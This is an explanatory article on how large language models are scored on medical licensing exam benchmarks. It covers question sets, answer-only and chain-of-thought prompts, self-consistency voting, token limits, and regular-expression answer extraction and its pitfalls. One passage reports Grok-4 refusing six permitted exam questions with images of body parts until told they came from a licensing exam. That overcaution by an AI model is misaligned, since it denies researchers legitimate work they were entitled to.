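# Scoring Large Language Models on Medical Examination Questions: Answer Extraction, Accuracy and Chain-of-Thought Prompting

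## How a medical examination score is produced

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Researchers and companies often test a model's medical knowledge with questions from the examinations that doctors take, usually in multiple-choice form. The model receives a question with lettered options and writes a reply. A second program picks one letter out of the reply and checks it against the answer key. The score reported in papers and press releases is the percentage of questions for which the letter matches the key.

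A model's percentage score depends on its medical knowledge, which questions the testers used, how they worded the request and how their program extracts the answer letter from the model's response. Two teams can therefore report different scores for the same model without either having made a mistake.

### The question sets

Many published scores come from four question sets. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues used all four to test Google models in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022).

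| Question set | Origin | Questions for scoring | Possible answers | Score without medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English part) | US licensing examination, real and mock | 1,273 (test) | four letters | 25%, by guessing |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance examinations | 4,183 (validation) or 6,150 (test) | four letters | 25%, by guessing |
| PubMedQA | abstracts of research articles | 500 (test) | yes, no, maybe | 55%, by always answering yes |
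| MMLU, medical subjects | US licensing questions and other sources | 1,089 in one selection | four letters | 25%, by guessing |

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from examination questions freely available online. The questions average 117 words, and many describe a patient at length before asking for a diagnosis, a treatment or a mechanism. To stay within fair-use law, Jin and colleagues shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from each question, leaving four. The deletion raises the expected score from random guessing from 20% to 25%. It must also have sometimes removed the wrong option most likely to tempt candidates, so MedQA is probably a little easier than the original examination.

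The MedMCQA questions are much shorter, about 13 words on average. In *MedMCQA*, Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) put questions from one Indian examination, NEET PG, into the validation set and questions they consider harder, from another examination, AIIMS PG, into the test set. Results reported under the name MedMCQA come from different sets of questions. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, scored models on the validation questions, while *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses the 6,150 test questions. Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedMCQA*, a page of results from the MedHELM test suite, covers 1,000 questions.

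*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from research articles rather than an examination. The articles have questions as titles, such as whether statins before heart surgery reduce a certain complication. The model reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. Of the expert-labelled questions, 55.2% have the answer yes, 33.8% no and 11.0% maybe. Always answering yes would therefore score 55.2% on these questions, so a score of 60% is poor, although it would be respectable on MedQA. A single human annotator reached 78.0%. Because the answers are words, a program that looks for option letters cannot extract them, and *MedAstra* (2026), a paper on answering medical questions from speech, calls for a separate yes/no/maybe rule. In a harder variant, which *SEMA-RAG* (2026) marks with an asterisk, the model does not get the abstract and has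 to find evidence itself.

MMLU is a general test with 57 subjects, a few of them medical. According to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), its "Professional Medicine" questions come from US licensing material, on which a test-taker at the 95th percentile gets about 87% right. Each subject has at least 100 test questions, so one answer changes a subject's score by at most one percentage point.

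### One question, five stages

Take an invented question in the style of MedQA:

> A 29-year-old woman has felt tired for three months and has heavy periods. Her haemoglobin is 9.6 g/dL, her red cells are small, and her ferritin is 5 ng/mL. What is the most likely cause of her anaemia?
> A: Folate deficiency. B: Iron deficiency. C: Vitamin B12 deficiency. D: Hereditary spherocytosis.

The answer key lists B as the correct option. Scoring the question takes five stages, and at each stage the testers make choices that the headline figure does not show.

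The tester first chooses which questions and answer options to include. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a public league table, uses 2,000 randomly drawn MedQA questions, which is more than the test set contains, so some must come from the training or development portions. Whether to include questions with images matters even more. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 99.26% of the text-only questions in the first of two German examinations, but 82.50% of the questions with images. Leaving out the image questions would therefore raise the model's score on that examination.

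The question then goes into a prompt, the full text that the model receives. The prompt may contain only the question, or add an instruction such as "finish with 'The answer is' and one letter". For *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) used each benchmark's original prompt if it had one, a community standard if it did not, and a prompt of their own only when neither was available. Cirkel and colleagues deliberately did not tell the models that the questions came from the German licensing examination. They suspect that this hurt performance on questions that depend on German guidelines or regulations.

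The model then generates text, such as "A low ferritin with small red cells means that her iron stores are empty. The answer is B." On another run it might word this differently or choose another option, because most systems pick each piece of text partly at random. Liévin and colleagues turned that randomness off for most of their tests, but for OpenAI's Codex model they generated 100 outputs per question and combined them into one answer. A model may also refuse to answer. When Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) tested four models on Japan's national medical examination in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, xAI's Grok-4 refused six questions with images of identifiable body parts. The researchers sent those questions again with a note that they came from a licensing examination, and got answers. Counting the refusals as wrong could have lowered Grok-4's score by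 up to 0.8 points.

The next step is the extraction rule, the whole procedure that turns an output into one answer. A rule that searches for "answer is" followed by a letter returns B for the reply above. A cruder rule that takes the first standalone capital letter from A to D returns A, the first word of the reply, and records folate deficiency. In early trials by Warner and colleagues, models lost credit for correct choices because of formatting, and even OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when told to answer concisely. In the Vals AI table, Cohere's Command R+ scored 2.65%. Blind guessing would score about 25%, so ignorance of medicine cannot explain the result. Vals AI notes that the model struggled with the required format and sometimes left out the letter. The score is this low even though Vals AI wrote a script to handle other common formats and checked the rest by hand.

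The last step is to compare the extracted answer with the key. Under the exact match rule, an answer scores 1 if it is identical to the key after any stated clean-up (such as changing "b" to "B") and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the share of questions that score 1. Errors can occur even at this step. The original program behind *MedAstra* searched each verdict for the string CORRECT, which also appears in INCORRECT, so it could count a wrong answer as right. The revised version requires strict equality, but nobody can recalculate the old scores without the original outputs.

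### Why multiple choice became the default

*Large Language Model Benchmarks in Medical Tasks* (2024) explains that many medical question sets derive from established examinations because those examinations are already multiple choice. Each question comes with an answer key, so a computer can mark thousands of answers without a clinician reading any of them.

Free-text answers were harder to grade. Warner and colleagues write that, among the older methods, human graders were expensive and did not scale, while programs that counted shared words failed on synonyms and abbreviations. Liévin and colleagues had one medical expert annotate 50 of a model's written explanations. In the same paper, they generated 100 Codex outputs per question, or about 127,000 on the MedQA test set alone.

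Exact match is convenient, but it gives full credit for a right answer even when the explanation is flawed. Of the 50 explanations the expert reviewed, 16 ended in the right answer, and four of those 16 contained wrong or insufficient knowledge. Exact match gives all 16 a score of 1. Singhal and colleagues also found that high accuracy can coexist with flawed explanations. Their model Flan-PaLM had the best accuracy on record on all four question sets, yet human evaluators found key gaps in its written answers.

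### From the pass mark to the high nineties

In 2020 the best system tested by Jin, Pan and colleagues, which passed textbook search results to a small language model, scored 36.7% on the English part of MedQA. Two years later Liévin and colleagues reported 60.2% with Codex, just above the pass mark, which they put at 60%. In December 2022 Singhal and colleagues reported 67.6%, more than 17 points above the previous best. Within half a year, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) reported 86.5% for Google's Med-PaLM 2. By April 2026 the top score in the Vals AI table was 96.52%, for OpenAI's o1, and the company had stopped running new models on MedQA because the scores no longer distinguished between them.

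Those numbers come from different prompts, samples and extraction rules, so they show the trend only roughly. Comparisons within one study are better evidence, and they also show scores rising. Cirkel and colleagues tested successive OpenAI models on one fixed set of recent German questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 66.16% of them right, and GPT-5.4 got 98.30%. *Performance stability despite iteration* summarises results from Bicknell and colleagues, who measured 60.0% for GPT-3.5, 81.1% for GPT-4 and 90.4% for GPT-4o on US licensing questions, compared with an average of 59.3% for medical students.

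The Japanese study is a good record of how the leading models performed in August 2025. Liu and colleagues typed all 793 usable questions from the 2019 and 2025 examinations into the models' chat windows, with reasoning features on and web search off. Two of the researchers marked the replies by hand against the official answer key.

| Model | Correct out of 793 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 771 | 97.2% |
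| GPT-5 | 764 | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 762 | 96.1% |
| Grok-4 | 758 | 95.6% |

None of the differences between models was statistically significant. GPT-4o had scored 89.2% in the same group's previous study. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the rise, since the Japanese ministry released the 2025 questions and answers after all four models' training cutoffs, and the models did about as well on them as on the 2019 questions.

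Newer results are higher still. The German examination board gave Cirkel and colleagues 7,485 questions with restricted access, which were less likely to have been in the models' training data. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.31% correctly on the first examination and 98.37% on the second, images included. The company OpenEvidence has announced a perfect score on the US licensing examination, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE*. For the 2026 Japanese examination, *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports 481 points for GLM-5.1, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers. Points differ from accuracy because some clinical questions in that examination count three times. Scores are much lower on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, where Warner and colleagues found a mean of about 24% across their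 models.

### Why two points matter more near the ceiling

A scoring fault that lowers a model's measured accuracy by two points usually matters more when the model is more accurate. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would appear to make 42 mistakes per hundred questions instead of 40, which would change few readers' opinion of it. A model at 96% would appear to make six instead of four, or 50% more. Two points can also matter at lower scores (Codex, at 60.2%, would have missed the pass mark), but a fault of that size could not have hidden the 17-point jump of December 2022. In the Vals AI table, losing two points would move o1 from first place to sixteenth.

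The same extraction fault also lowers a more accurate model's score by more. When a program fails to find an answer letter and records a 0, the score falls only if the model's answer was right. If this happens to a random 2% of replies, a model that is right 50% of the time drops 1 percentage point, and a model that is right 96% of the time drops about 1.9 points.

Chance also makes scores harder to compare. Cirkel and colleagues put each question to each model only once, and they warn against reading much into small gaps between the leading models. On the text-only questions of the first German examination, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.63% and GLM-5, an earlier relative of GLM-5.1, scored 99.10%. To distinguish the models more clearly, the researchers picked out the 93 questions that at least two of the top models had missed. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.25% and GLM-5 scored 75.27%. The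 researchers acknowledge that this comparison is partly circular, because they selected the questions based on the models' own errors.

A scoring choice had an effect of about this size on the Japanese results. In 31 of the wrong answers, the model picked the correct option but added at least one more to a question that allowed only one. GPT-5 did this in 12 of its 29 errors. If the markers had accepted any reply that included the correct option, its accuracy would have risen from 96.3% to 97.9%, a gain almost as large as the gap between the best and worst of the four models. The official rules support the stricter marking that Liu and colleagues applied. However, the instruction to choose one option appears at the start of each section of the examination, and the researchers entered most questions separately, in fresh chats with no added prompt, so the models may never have received it.

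## Answer-only and chain-of-thought prompts

Most studies state in every prompt how the model should reply, and they use two basic instructions. In the answer-only setting, the model must give the option without any written reasoning. In the chain-of-thought setting, it writes out its reasoning before giving the option.

### A template for each setting

An answer-only prompt can be very short:

> This is a multiple-choice medical examination. Reply with the letter of the best option and nothing else.
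> [Question] [Options A to D]

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, sent 71 models an answer-only prompt that excluded even punctuation from the reply. The ideal reply to the anaemia question above is the single character B.

A chain-of-thought prompt also has to settle how the reply ends:

> [Question] [Options A to D]
> Reason through the case step by step. Then write a last line of the form "The answer is X", where X is one letter from A to D.

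The reasoning has to come before the answer. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it, so an explanation that follows the answer letter cannot change it. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the technique, tested this on school mathematics problems by putting the chain of thought after the answer. Accuracy was about the same as with no chain of thought. A request for "the answer and a short explanation" is therefore closer to an answer-only prompt than it looks.

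Papers do not use these labels consistently. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) uses "answer-only" for a prompt that contains the question and options but no instruction. It uses "zero-shot direct" for a prompt with an instruction to give only the letter, where "zero-shot" means the prompt includes no worked examples.

### One call or two

The chain-of-thought template above produces the reasoning and the answer in one output, from one call to the model. The scoring program must then find the answer inside a text that may name all four options, some of them only to reject them. Liévin and colleagues avoided this problem with a two-step scheme that Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, had devised:

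1. The first call contains the question, the options and the words "Let's think step by step". The model continues with its reasoning.
2. The program joins the question, the cue and the reasoning into one text, adds "Therefore, among A through D, the answer is", and sends everything back. The model continues with a letter.

The second call works because a language model continues the text it receives, and an option letter is a very likely continuation of that sentence. For the anaemia question, the first call might return three sentences about ferritin and iron stores, and the second might return only "B". The program looks for the answer only in the second output.

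The answer-only prompt that Liévin and colleagues used ends in almost the same words, "among A through D, the answer is". Their two settings therefore produce final outputs of the same form and differ mainly in whether a chain of thought comes first. This makes the two-call scheme better than the one-call scheme for measuring the effect of reasoning.

However, the second call also makes the model choose an option when its reasoning has not led to one. Of the chains that the medical expert reviewed for Liévin and colleagues, 34 led to wrong answers, and 47% of those were inconclusive, meaning that the model had not narrowed the options down to one. In a one-call reply, a chain like that might never state an answer, but the second call adds one that will sometimes be right by luck.

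The wording of the cue seems to matter less. Liévin and colleagues tried 29 alternatives to "Let's think step by step" and chose four for full testing, including "Let's derive the differential diagnosis". None of the four did significantly better than the original.

### Worked examples

In few-shot prompting, researchers put a few solved questions before the one they want answered. In an answer-only prompt, each example consists of a question, its options and the correct letter. A chain-of-thought prompt adds an explanation before the letter. Models tend to copy the pattern, so the examples convey the format of the reply as well as a way of reasoning. If every example ends in "The answer is" and a letter, the model's reply usually does too, so few-shot prompts can do without a second call to extract the answer, as Kojima and colleagues point out.

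Codex depended on the five examples in each prompt to reach the US pass mark, and it wrote noticeably worse chains of thought when Liévin and colleagues removed them. However, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) found in *From Medprompt to o1* that five examples lowered the MedQA score of o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons without being prompted to.

Researchers also have to decide which examples to show. Medprompt, an earlier method, searches a pool of solved questions for the ones most similar to each test question. It pairs them with explanations written by GPT-4, leaving out any explanation that disagreed with the answer key. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried three hand-picked examples, random examples, examples from the same medical specialty, a set in which each letter was correct equally often, and two reorderings of the hand-picked set.

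### Self-consistency

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so in principle it writes the same chain every time. At higher temperatures the chains differ, and some of them end in different answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, made use of this variation. Their method, self-consistency, samples several chains for one question, extracts an answer from each and takes the most common one. If the extracted answers are a₁ to aₘ, the final answer is the option a that maximises

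Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if chain i ended in option a, and 0 otherwise. The wording of the chains plays no part in the vote.

Suppose five chains for the anaemia question end in B, D, B, A and B. Option B is correct and has the most votes, so the question scores 1, although a chain picked at random from the five would be wrong two times in five. If two of the B chains had stopped before giving an answer, A, B and D would have one vote each, and the score would depend on the tie-breaking rule.

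Voting favours whichever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. If every chain ends in either the right answer or one particular wrong answer, and each chain has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote among five chains is right about 68% of the time. If each chain's chance is 40%, the vote is right only about 32% of the time.

Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its chain. On one set of school mathematics problems, the unweighted vote scored 74.4%, weighting by the raw probability scored 59.9%, and weighting by a probability adjusted for the chain's length scored 74.1%. Medprompt shuffles the answer options before each run to cancel out any preference for a position, so its program must translate each letter back to the original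 option before counting the votes.

Repeated sampling can be expensive. Nori and colleagues put the cost of a five-run vote with o1-preview on the MedQA test set at about $500 at October 2024 prices, compared with about $5 for GPT-4o with a few examples in the prompt.

### The token limit

Researchers usually cap the number of tokens a model may write per output. An answer-only reply needs one or two tokens, while a chain of thought may need hundreds. If the chain reaches the cap before its last line, the output contains no final answer.

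Sadanandan and Behzadan allowed 256 tokens, very roughly 190 English words. They considered this sufficient for reasoning, but one of their examples suggests it was not. The question describes a white patch in a baby's mouth, and the correct answer is D, candidiasis. MedGemma, Google's medical model, gave D when asked for just the letter. When told to reason, it began with "A) Tuberculosis", wrote that this is rare in children, moved on to option B and reached the limit mid-sentence. They recorded its answer as A.

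The printed chain of thought in this example stops before it reaches option D. The extraction rule took the first valid letter in the output, so the recorded A is probably just the label of the first option the model discussed. A higher output limit might have produced a D, although the paper presents the example as a case in which reasoning misled the model.

In a two-call scheme, the effect of the same cap would be harder to see, because the second call would still return a letter, though one based on unfinished reasoning. In either scheme, researchers can check for the problem by counting the outputs that stopped at the cap.

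### Models that reason without a prompt

For models such as GPT-3.5, the prompt largely determines whether any reasoning comes before the answer. Developers train models with built-in reasoning to reason before they answer, even if the prompt doesn't ask for it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early example. OpenAI hides the model's reasoning from users but reports how many tokens it took and charges for them. When Nori and colleagues told o1-preview to give only the final answer, it could still reason in these hidden tokens, so an instruction to reply with one letter doesn't stop such a model from reasoning first.

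A model's hidden reasoning can be much longer than the rest of its output. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at several levels of "effort", a setting that controls how much the model reasons. The model used an average of 472 reasoning tokens per question at low effort and 3,287 at high effort, about seven times as many. The rest of the output averaged 49 tokens at low effort and 43 at high effort, so a reader could not tell from its length that the model had reasoned more.

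Some models have separate settings for reasoning and for the visible answer. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025), GPT-5 has four levels of reasoning effort and three levels of "verbosity", which controls the length of the visible answer. Users can combine any effort level with any verbosity level, for example to get long reasoning and a short answer.

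For the German results in the previous section, Cirkel and colleagues told every model to return a single letter, but they also set built-in reasoning to its highest level in every model that had it. The answer-only prompt alone would therefore mislead a reader about the leading models' scores of 98% and 99%, because these models reasoned before answering. The researchers added a "step by step" instruction and a second call only for three models without built-in reasoning, to avoid mixing prompted and built-in reasoning in the others.

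*Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used the two-call scheme for both GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-4o reasoned only in the first call, in its visible chain. GPT-5 could also reason internally, both before writing the visible chain and before giving the answer letter. GPT-5's lead in that study may therefore be due to extra reasoning as well as better medical knowledge.

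The prompt matters again when users turn built-in reasoning down. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a study of a Korean mathematics examination, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort used about 8 tokens per question with an answer-only prompt and 538 with a prompt to reason. At high effort it used 6,442.

A cleaner test for a model with adjustable effort is to keep the prompt the same and change the effort. *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (2025) always required the answer as a single capital letter and varied the effort from minimal to high. Some newer models also have a level called "none". Effort levels can be compared within one model but not between models because, as *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) notes, their names mean different things in different models. Cirkel and colleagues likewise warn that the highest settings of different providers do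 not represent equal amounts of computation.

Hidden reasoning can also use up the token limit. Luo and colleagues set a limit of 3,000 tokens and a low reasoning level for all 71 models. In *KCSAT-ML*, GPT-5 averaged 2,000 tokens at low effort and 3,808 at medium. Medical questions may take less reasoning than mathematics, but if the limit includes hidden tokens, a model could reach it before writing its answer.

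### What a fair comparison keeps the same

To find out what reasoning adds, researchers should change only whether the model reasons before it answers. The rest of the procedure needs to stay the same:

| Keep the same | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Questions | One set may simply be easier. |
| Option order | Some models favour certain positions in the list. |
| Worked examples | Examples can raise or lower a score by themselves. Only the explanations in them should differ. |
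| Temperature and number of samples | A vote over 40 chains against a single answer-only reply would measure voting as well as reasoning. |
| Token limit | A low limit cuts off chains but not single letters, so the shared limit must leave room for the longest chains. |
| Extraction method | A rule that reads a lone "B" without trouble may fail on a page of reasoning. |

Researchers cannot always control these settings. OpenAI fixed o1-preview's temperature at 1, so Nori and colleagues ran each test three times and reported the average.

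The phrase used to elicit the final answer can determine whether reasoning appears to help. Kojima and colleagues tested an OpenAI model with two such phrases on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. With a phrase adapted to the answer format, the model scored 12.7% without reasoning and 54.8% with it, an apparent gain of 42 points. With the plain phrase "The answer is", it scored 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it, a loss of two points. Guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% almost certainly reflects replies that the program could not read as yes or no.

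Researchers need to publish the exact prompts they use. Sadanandan and Behzadan do so, but their paper contains two versions of the chain-of-thought prompt. The one in the list of templates tells the model to think step by step. The one beside the sample outputs also tells it to analyse each option, which encourages longer chains of thought that a 256-token limit is more likely to cut off.

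## Extracting the answer with regular expressions

Scoring programs usually find the chosen letter in a model's reply with regular expressions, which are patterns that a program searches for in text. The search can fail by returning no answer (a miss) or by returning something other than the intended answer (a wrong extraction). The intended answer is the option that a careful human reader would say the model chose. Researchers can count misses easily, but a wrong extraction looks like any other answer in the results, so they can only notice it by reading the output.

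### The notation

Most characters in a regular expression stand for themselves, so the pattern `answer is` finds exactly those words. A few have special meanings:

| Notation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `[A-D]` | character class: any one character from the set | finds the B in "B12" and the C in "Check" |
| `\b` | word boundary: the edge of a word | `\b[A-D]\b` finds the B in "hepatitis B" but nothing in "B12" |
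| `( )` | group: the part of the match that the program keeps | `answer is ([A-D])` finds "answer is B" and returns B |
| `\(` and `\)` | ordinary round brackets | `\(([A-D])\)` finds "(B)" and returns B |
| `?` | the character before it is optional | `\(?` allows for an opening bracket but does not require one |

A word boundary is a position with a letter, digit or underscore on one side and any other character, or either end of the text, on the other. There is no boundary between the B and the 1 in "B12", but there is one between a letter and a hyphen, so `\b[A-D]\b` finds the C in "C-reactive protein" and the D in "D-dimer". Medical writing contains many single letters (vitamin D, influenza A, protein C, group B streptococcus), so searching for them is probably riskier in medicine than in most subjects.

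Leaving out a word boundary can cause a wrong extraction. If a model replies "The answer is Crohn's disease", the pattern `answer is ([A-D])` returns C, regardless of which option Crohn's disease was. With `\b` after the group, the pattern doesn't match, and the program can then compare the reply with the text of the options.

### One output, four results

Take this constructed output, in which the intended answer is C:

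> `A positive surface antigen rules out option D. The best answer is **(C)**. Check her immunity to hepatitis B first.`

Four simple rules give four different results:

| Rule | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First standalone letter | `\b[A-D]\b`, first match | A |
| Letter after "answer is" | `answer is [A-D]` | nothing |
| Letter in brackets | `\([A-D]\)` | C |
| Last standalone letter | `\b[A-D]\b`, last match | B |

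The A is the first word of the output, and the B is part of the name of a disease. The "answer is" pattern fails because two asterisks (which mark bold type) and a bracket stand between "is" and the letter. Only the bracket rule works, because this model happened to put its choice in brackets. The errors could also raise the score. If the correct answer were A or B, one of the standalone-letter rules would credit a wrong answer.

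Wu, Koo and colleagues (2025) used the first of these rules in *AutoMedPrompt*, searching for the first standalone letter from A to E when they scored Meta's Llama 3 on MedQA and a set of kidney-medicine questions. Many MedQA questions begin with words like "A 29-year-old woman", so a reply that starts by restating the case would count as A. Wu and colleagues also used prompt instructions and manual checks, which should have caught some of these errors. For chain-of-thought replies, they searched only between the tags where the model had to put its answer, which avoids the problem as long as the model uses the tags.

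### Cleaning the text first

A better rule first removes any formatting that stops the pattern from matching the letter, a step programmers call normalisation. Once the asterisks are gone, the pattern `answer is \(?([A-D])\b` finds C in the constructed output. The rule should also remove repeated spaces, line breaks and commands from LaTeX, a typesetting language that models often use for mathematics. In LaTeX a final answer may look like `\boxed{C}` or `\boxed{\text{C}}`. Chinese and Japanese text sometimes contains wide versions of the Latin letters, which the rule should convert to ordinary ones.

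If the output includes the model's built-in reasoning, the program should also delete everything up to the marker that ends it. Otherwise it may pick up an option that the model considered and rejected.

Converting text to lowercase is riskier. It helps when the whole reply is "b" and the answer key has "B", but in a paragraph it makes option A look the same as the article "a". A program that searches for single letters should therefore preserve case.

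HELM, a general test suite from Stanford, depends almost entirely on this kind of clean-up. According to *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025), it lowercases the reply, removes white space, punctuation and articles, and compares the result with the key. A reply of "**(C)**" becomes "c" and matches a key cleaned in the same way. The constructed output would still be three sentences long after cleaning, so it would score 0. The method therefore suits answer-only prompts much better than chain-of-thought prompts.

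A program that followed these steps literally would delete the answer "A" when it removed articles. If it cleaned the answer key in the same way, the two empty texts would match, but a reply of only "The" would also match the empty key.

### Strict patterns, then looser ones

After cleaning the text, a program usually tries a strict pattern that matches the wording requested in the prompt. Rawat, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *DiversityMedQA*, told models to finish with a line containing "The answer is" and their choice. A pattern built on that phrase almost always works if the model follows the instruction, but it finds nothing if the model writes "I would choose C" instead, and the program then has to try a looser pattern.

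The order of the patterns matters because the program stops at the first one that fits. If the bracket pattern came before the "answer is" pattern, the program would extract B from "The answer is C, although (B) is tempting."

Many researchers run benchmarks with lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program that offers both strict and flexible matching. Jo and colleagues adapted these two rules and added three of their own to test reasoning models on MMLU. All five take the last match if there are several. Applied to the constructed output about hepatitis B, they give these results:

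| Rule | What it searches for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| strict-match | text after "The answer is", "The answer:" or "The final answer:" | nothing |
| flexible-extract | a letter from A to D in round brackets | C |
| instructed-format | an "answer" field with one letter, which the prompt asks for | nothing |
| answer-is-correct | a longer list of phrases, such as "correct answer is" or "is the correct" | C |
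| last-extract | a single capital from A to D with no letter or digit next to it | B |

The strict rule fails here because the output has "The best answer is" where the pattern requires "The answer is". It can also fail when a model uses the exact phrase. The relevant part of the pattern is:

`(?<=The answer is )(.*)(?=.)`

The first part requires the phrase to come just before the match. The middle part, `.*`, takes as many characters as it can. The last part requires one more character after them. Its author probably had a full stop in mind, but in a regular expression a plain `.` stands for any character. The results are as follows:

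- "The answer is B." gives "B".
- "The answer is B", with nothing after the letter, gives an empty text, because the pattern has to leave one character over and the only one available is the B.
- "The answer is B because her ferritin is low." gives "B because her ferritin is low", which is not identical to the key.

The pattern for last-extract has a similar weakness:

`[^a-zA-Z0-9]([A-D])[^a-zA-Z0-9]`

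At the start of a character class, `^` means "anything except", so the pattern requires a character that is neither a letter nor a digit on each side of the option letter. It therefore misses a reply of just "B", which has no characters on either side. The pattern `\b[A-D]\b` would find it, because the beginning and end of a text count as word boundaries.

Jo and colleagues give a real example of how much the choice of rule can matter. Qwen3-32B ended a reply with "the correct answer is:" and then the text of an option, wrapped in LaTeX commands. The strict rule found nothing. The LaTeX commands prevented the answer-is-correct rule from matching the final statement, so it extracted an answer from the model's reasoning instead. The instructed-format rule extracted the option's text, which could not match a key made of letters. The last-extract rule returned C, a unit of measurement in the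 option's text. Only flexible-extract found the intended answer.

Adding more phrases reduces misses but creates new ways to extract the wrong letter. When an examination question requires picking the false statement, a model may write "A is correct, B is correct, D is correct, so the exception is C". A rule that matches "is correct" returns A or D, depending on whether it takes the first or the last match. Jo and colleagues identify such questions as a weakness of rules built to find the "correct" answer.

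### First match or last match

A regular expression may match several candidate answers, so the extraction rule must specify which one to use. The last match is the natural choice for a chain of thought, because the conclusion comes at the end and the model may correct itself along the way. The first match is better when the model answers immediately and then explains why the other options are wrong.

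Taking the last match also fails if a model doesn't stop after answering. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers asked ClinicalGPT-R1, a medical model, how to stop a cough. It answered several times, then generated a multiple-choice question about the sodium-potassium pump and answered that too, concluding that "the correct answer is: A". If the model did this after an examination question, a last-match rule would score its answer to the wrong question. Ren and colleagues suspect a fault in the published version of the model.

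To compare models, Ren and colleagues used each study's own scoring procedure if its code was public. For general models and studies without public code, they used a single shared procedure. It first searches for a letter inside `\boxed{}`, which their prompt requests. If there is no box, it searches for a phrase such as "Final Answer" and keeps only the text after it. Next it tries patterns for option letters, and finally compares the output with the text of the options.

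Because some models answer early and others late, they then scored each dataset twice, once with the first valid candidate in each output and once with the last, and reported the higher accuracy. The aim is reasonable, but the method biases results upward. If F is the accuracy with first matches and L the accuracy with last matches, the reported figure is

max(F, L) = (F + L)/2 + |F − L|/2.

The last term is never negative, so the reported figure exceeds the average of the two whenever they differ, even by chance. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions and the two rules return the same letter for 900 of them. For each of the other 100, exactly one rule returns the correct letter, and it is equally likely to be either. Each rule then gets 50 of these questions right on average, but the better of the two gets about 54. The reported accuracy is therefore about 0.4 percentage points above the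 average of the two, although neither rule is better.

The bias is smaller when one rule clearly works best for the model, because that rule would almost always be chosen. It disappears for a model that always replies with a single letter, since the first and last matches are then the same. If a boxed letter is always taken as the answer, only outputs without a box can contribute to the bias. The method therefore favours models that write long responses and do not follow the requested format.

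An inflation of half a point would not change the main results of Ren and colleagues. For example, Google's MedGemma 4B averaged 0.516 over eight benchmarks, compared with 0.440 for the general model it was built from. But two other medical models in the same comparison averaged 0.578 and 0.579, and a gap that small could easily come from the scoring. Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing between first and last match on a separate set of questions and using that choice for the test.

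### What to do with a miss

When no pattern matches, the program still has to record a result. Jo and colleagues count a miss as a wrong answer. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, define extraction as a function that assigns one of the question's options to every possible output, so extraction by patterns needs a fallback for misses. They describe choosing an option at random as the standard fallback.

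*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, which lowers the expected guessing score from 25% to 10%. According to *MMLU Pro*, a summary of the benchmark paper, the scoring program first uses a regular expression to look for "The answer is (X)", then tries a backup pattern, and picks a random option if both fail. *Ollama MMLU Pro*, an adapted version of the script, keeps the random choice and includes correct guesses in the total score.

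If a share m of the outputs are misses and each question has k options, random guessing adds m/k to the accuracy on average. With a miss rate of 8%, that is 2 percentage points for four options and 0.8 for ten. Neither fallback recovers the answer expressed in the output. If 90% of the answers in the missed outputs were correct, a careful human reader would add 7.2 points to the accuracy by reading them. Counting misses as wrong loses all 7.2 points, while guessing among four options loses 5.2.

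Replacing misses with random guesses brings the score slightly closer to the model's true accuracy in this example, but it also hides the fault. Command R+ scored 2.65%, which revealed its formatting problem. With guessing, a model like it would score about 25%, and readers would conclude that it knew no medicine. The same outputs can also get a different score each time the program runs, unless the researchers fix the sequence of random numbers.

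Nowak and colleagues use a different fallback. They ask models for the text of the chosen option instead of its letter. If their patterns fail, the program picks the option closest in meaning to the last sentence of the output. They report that this fallback is rarely needed.

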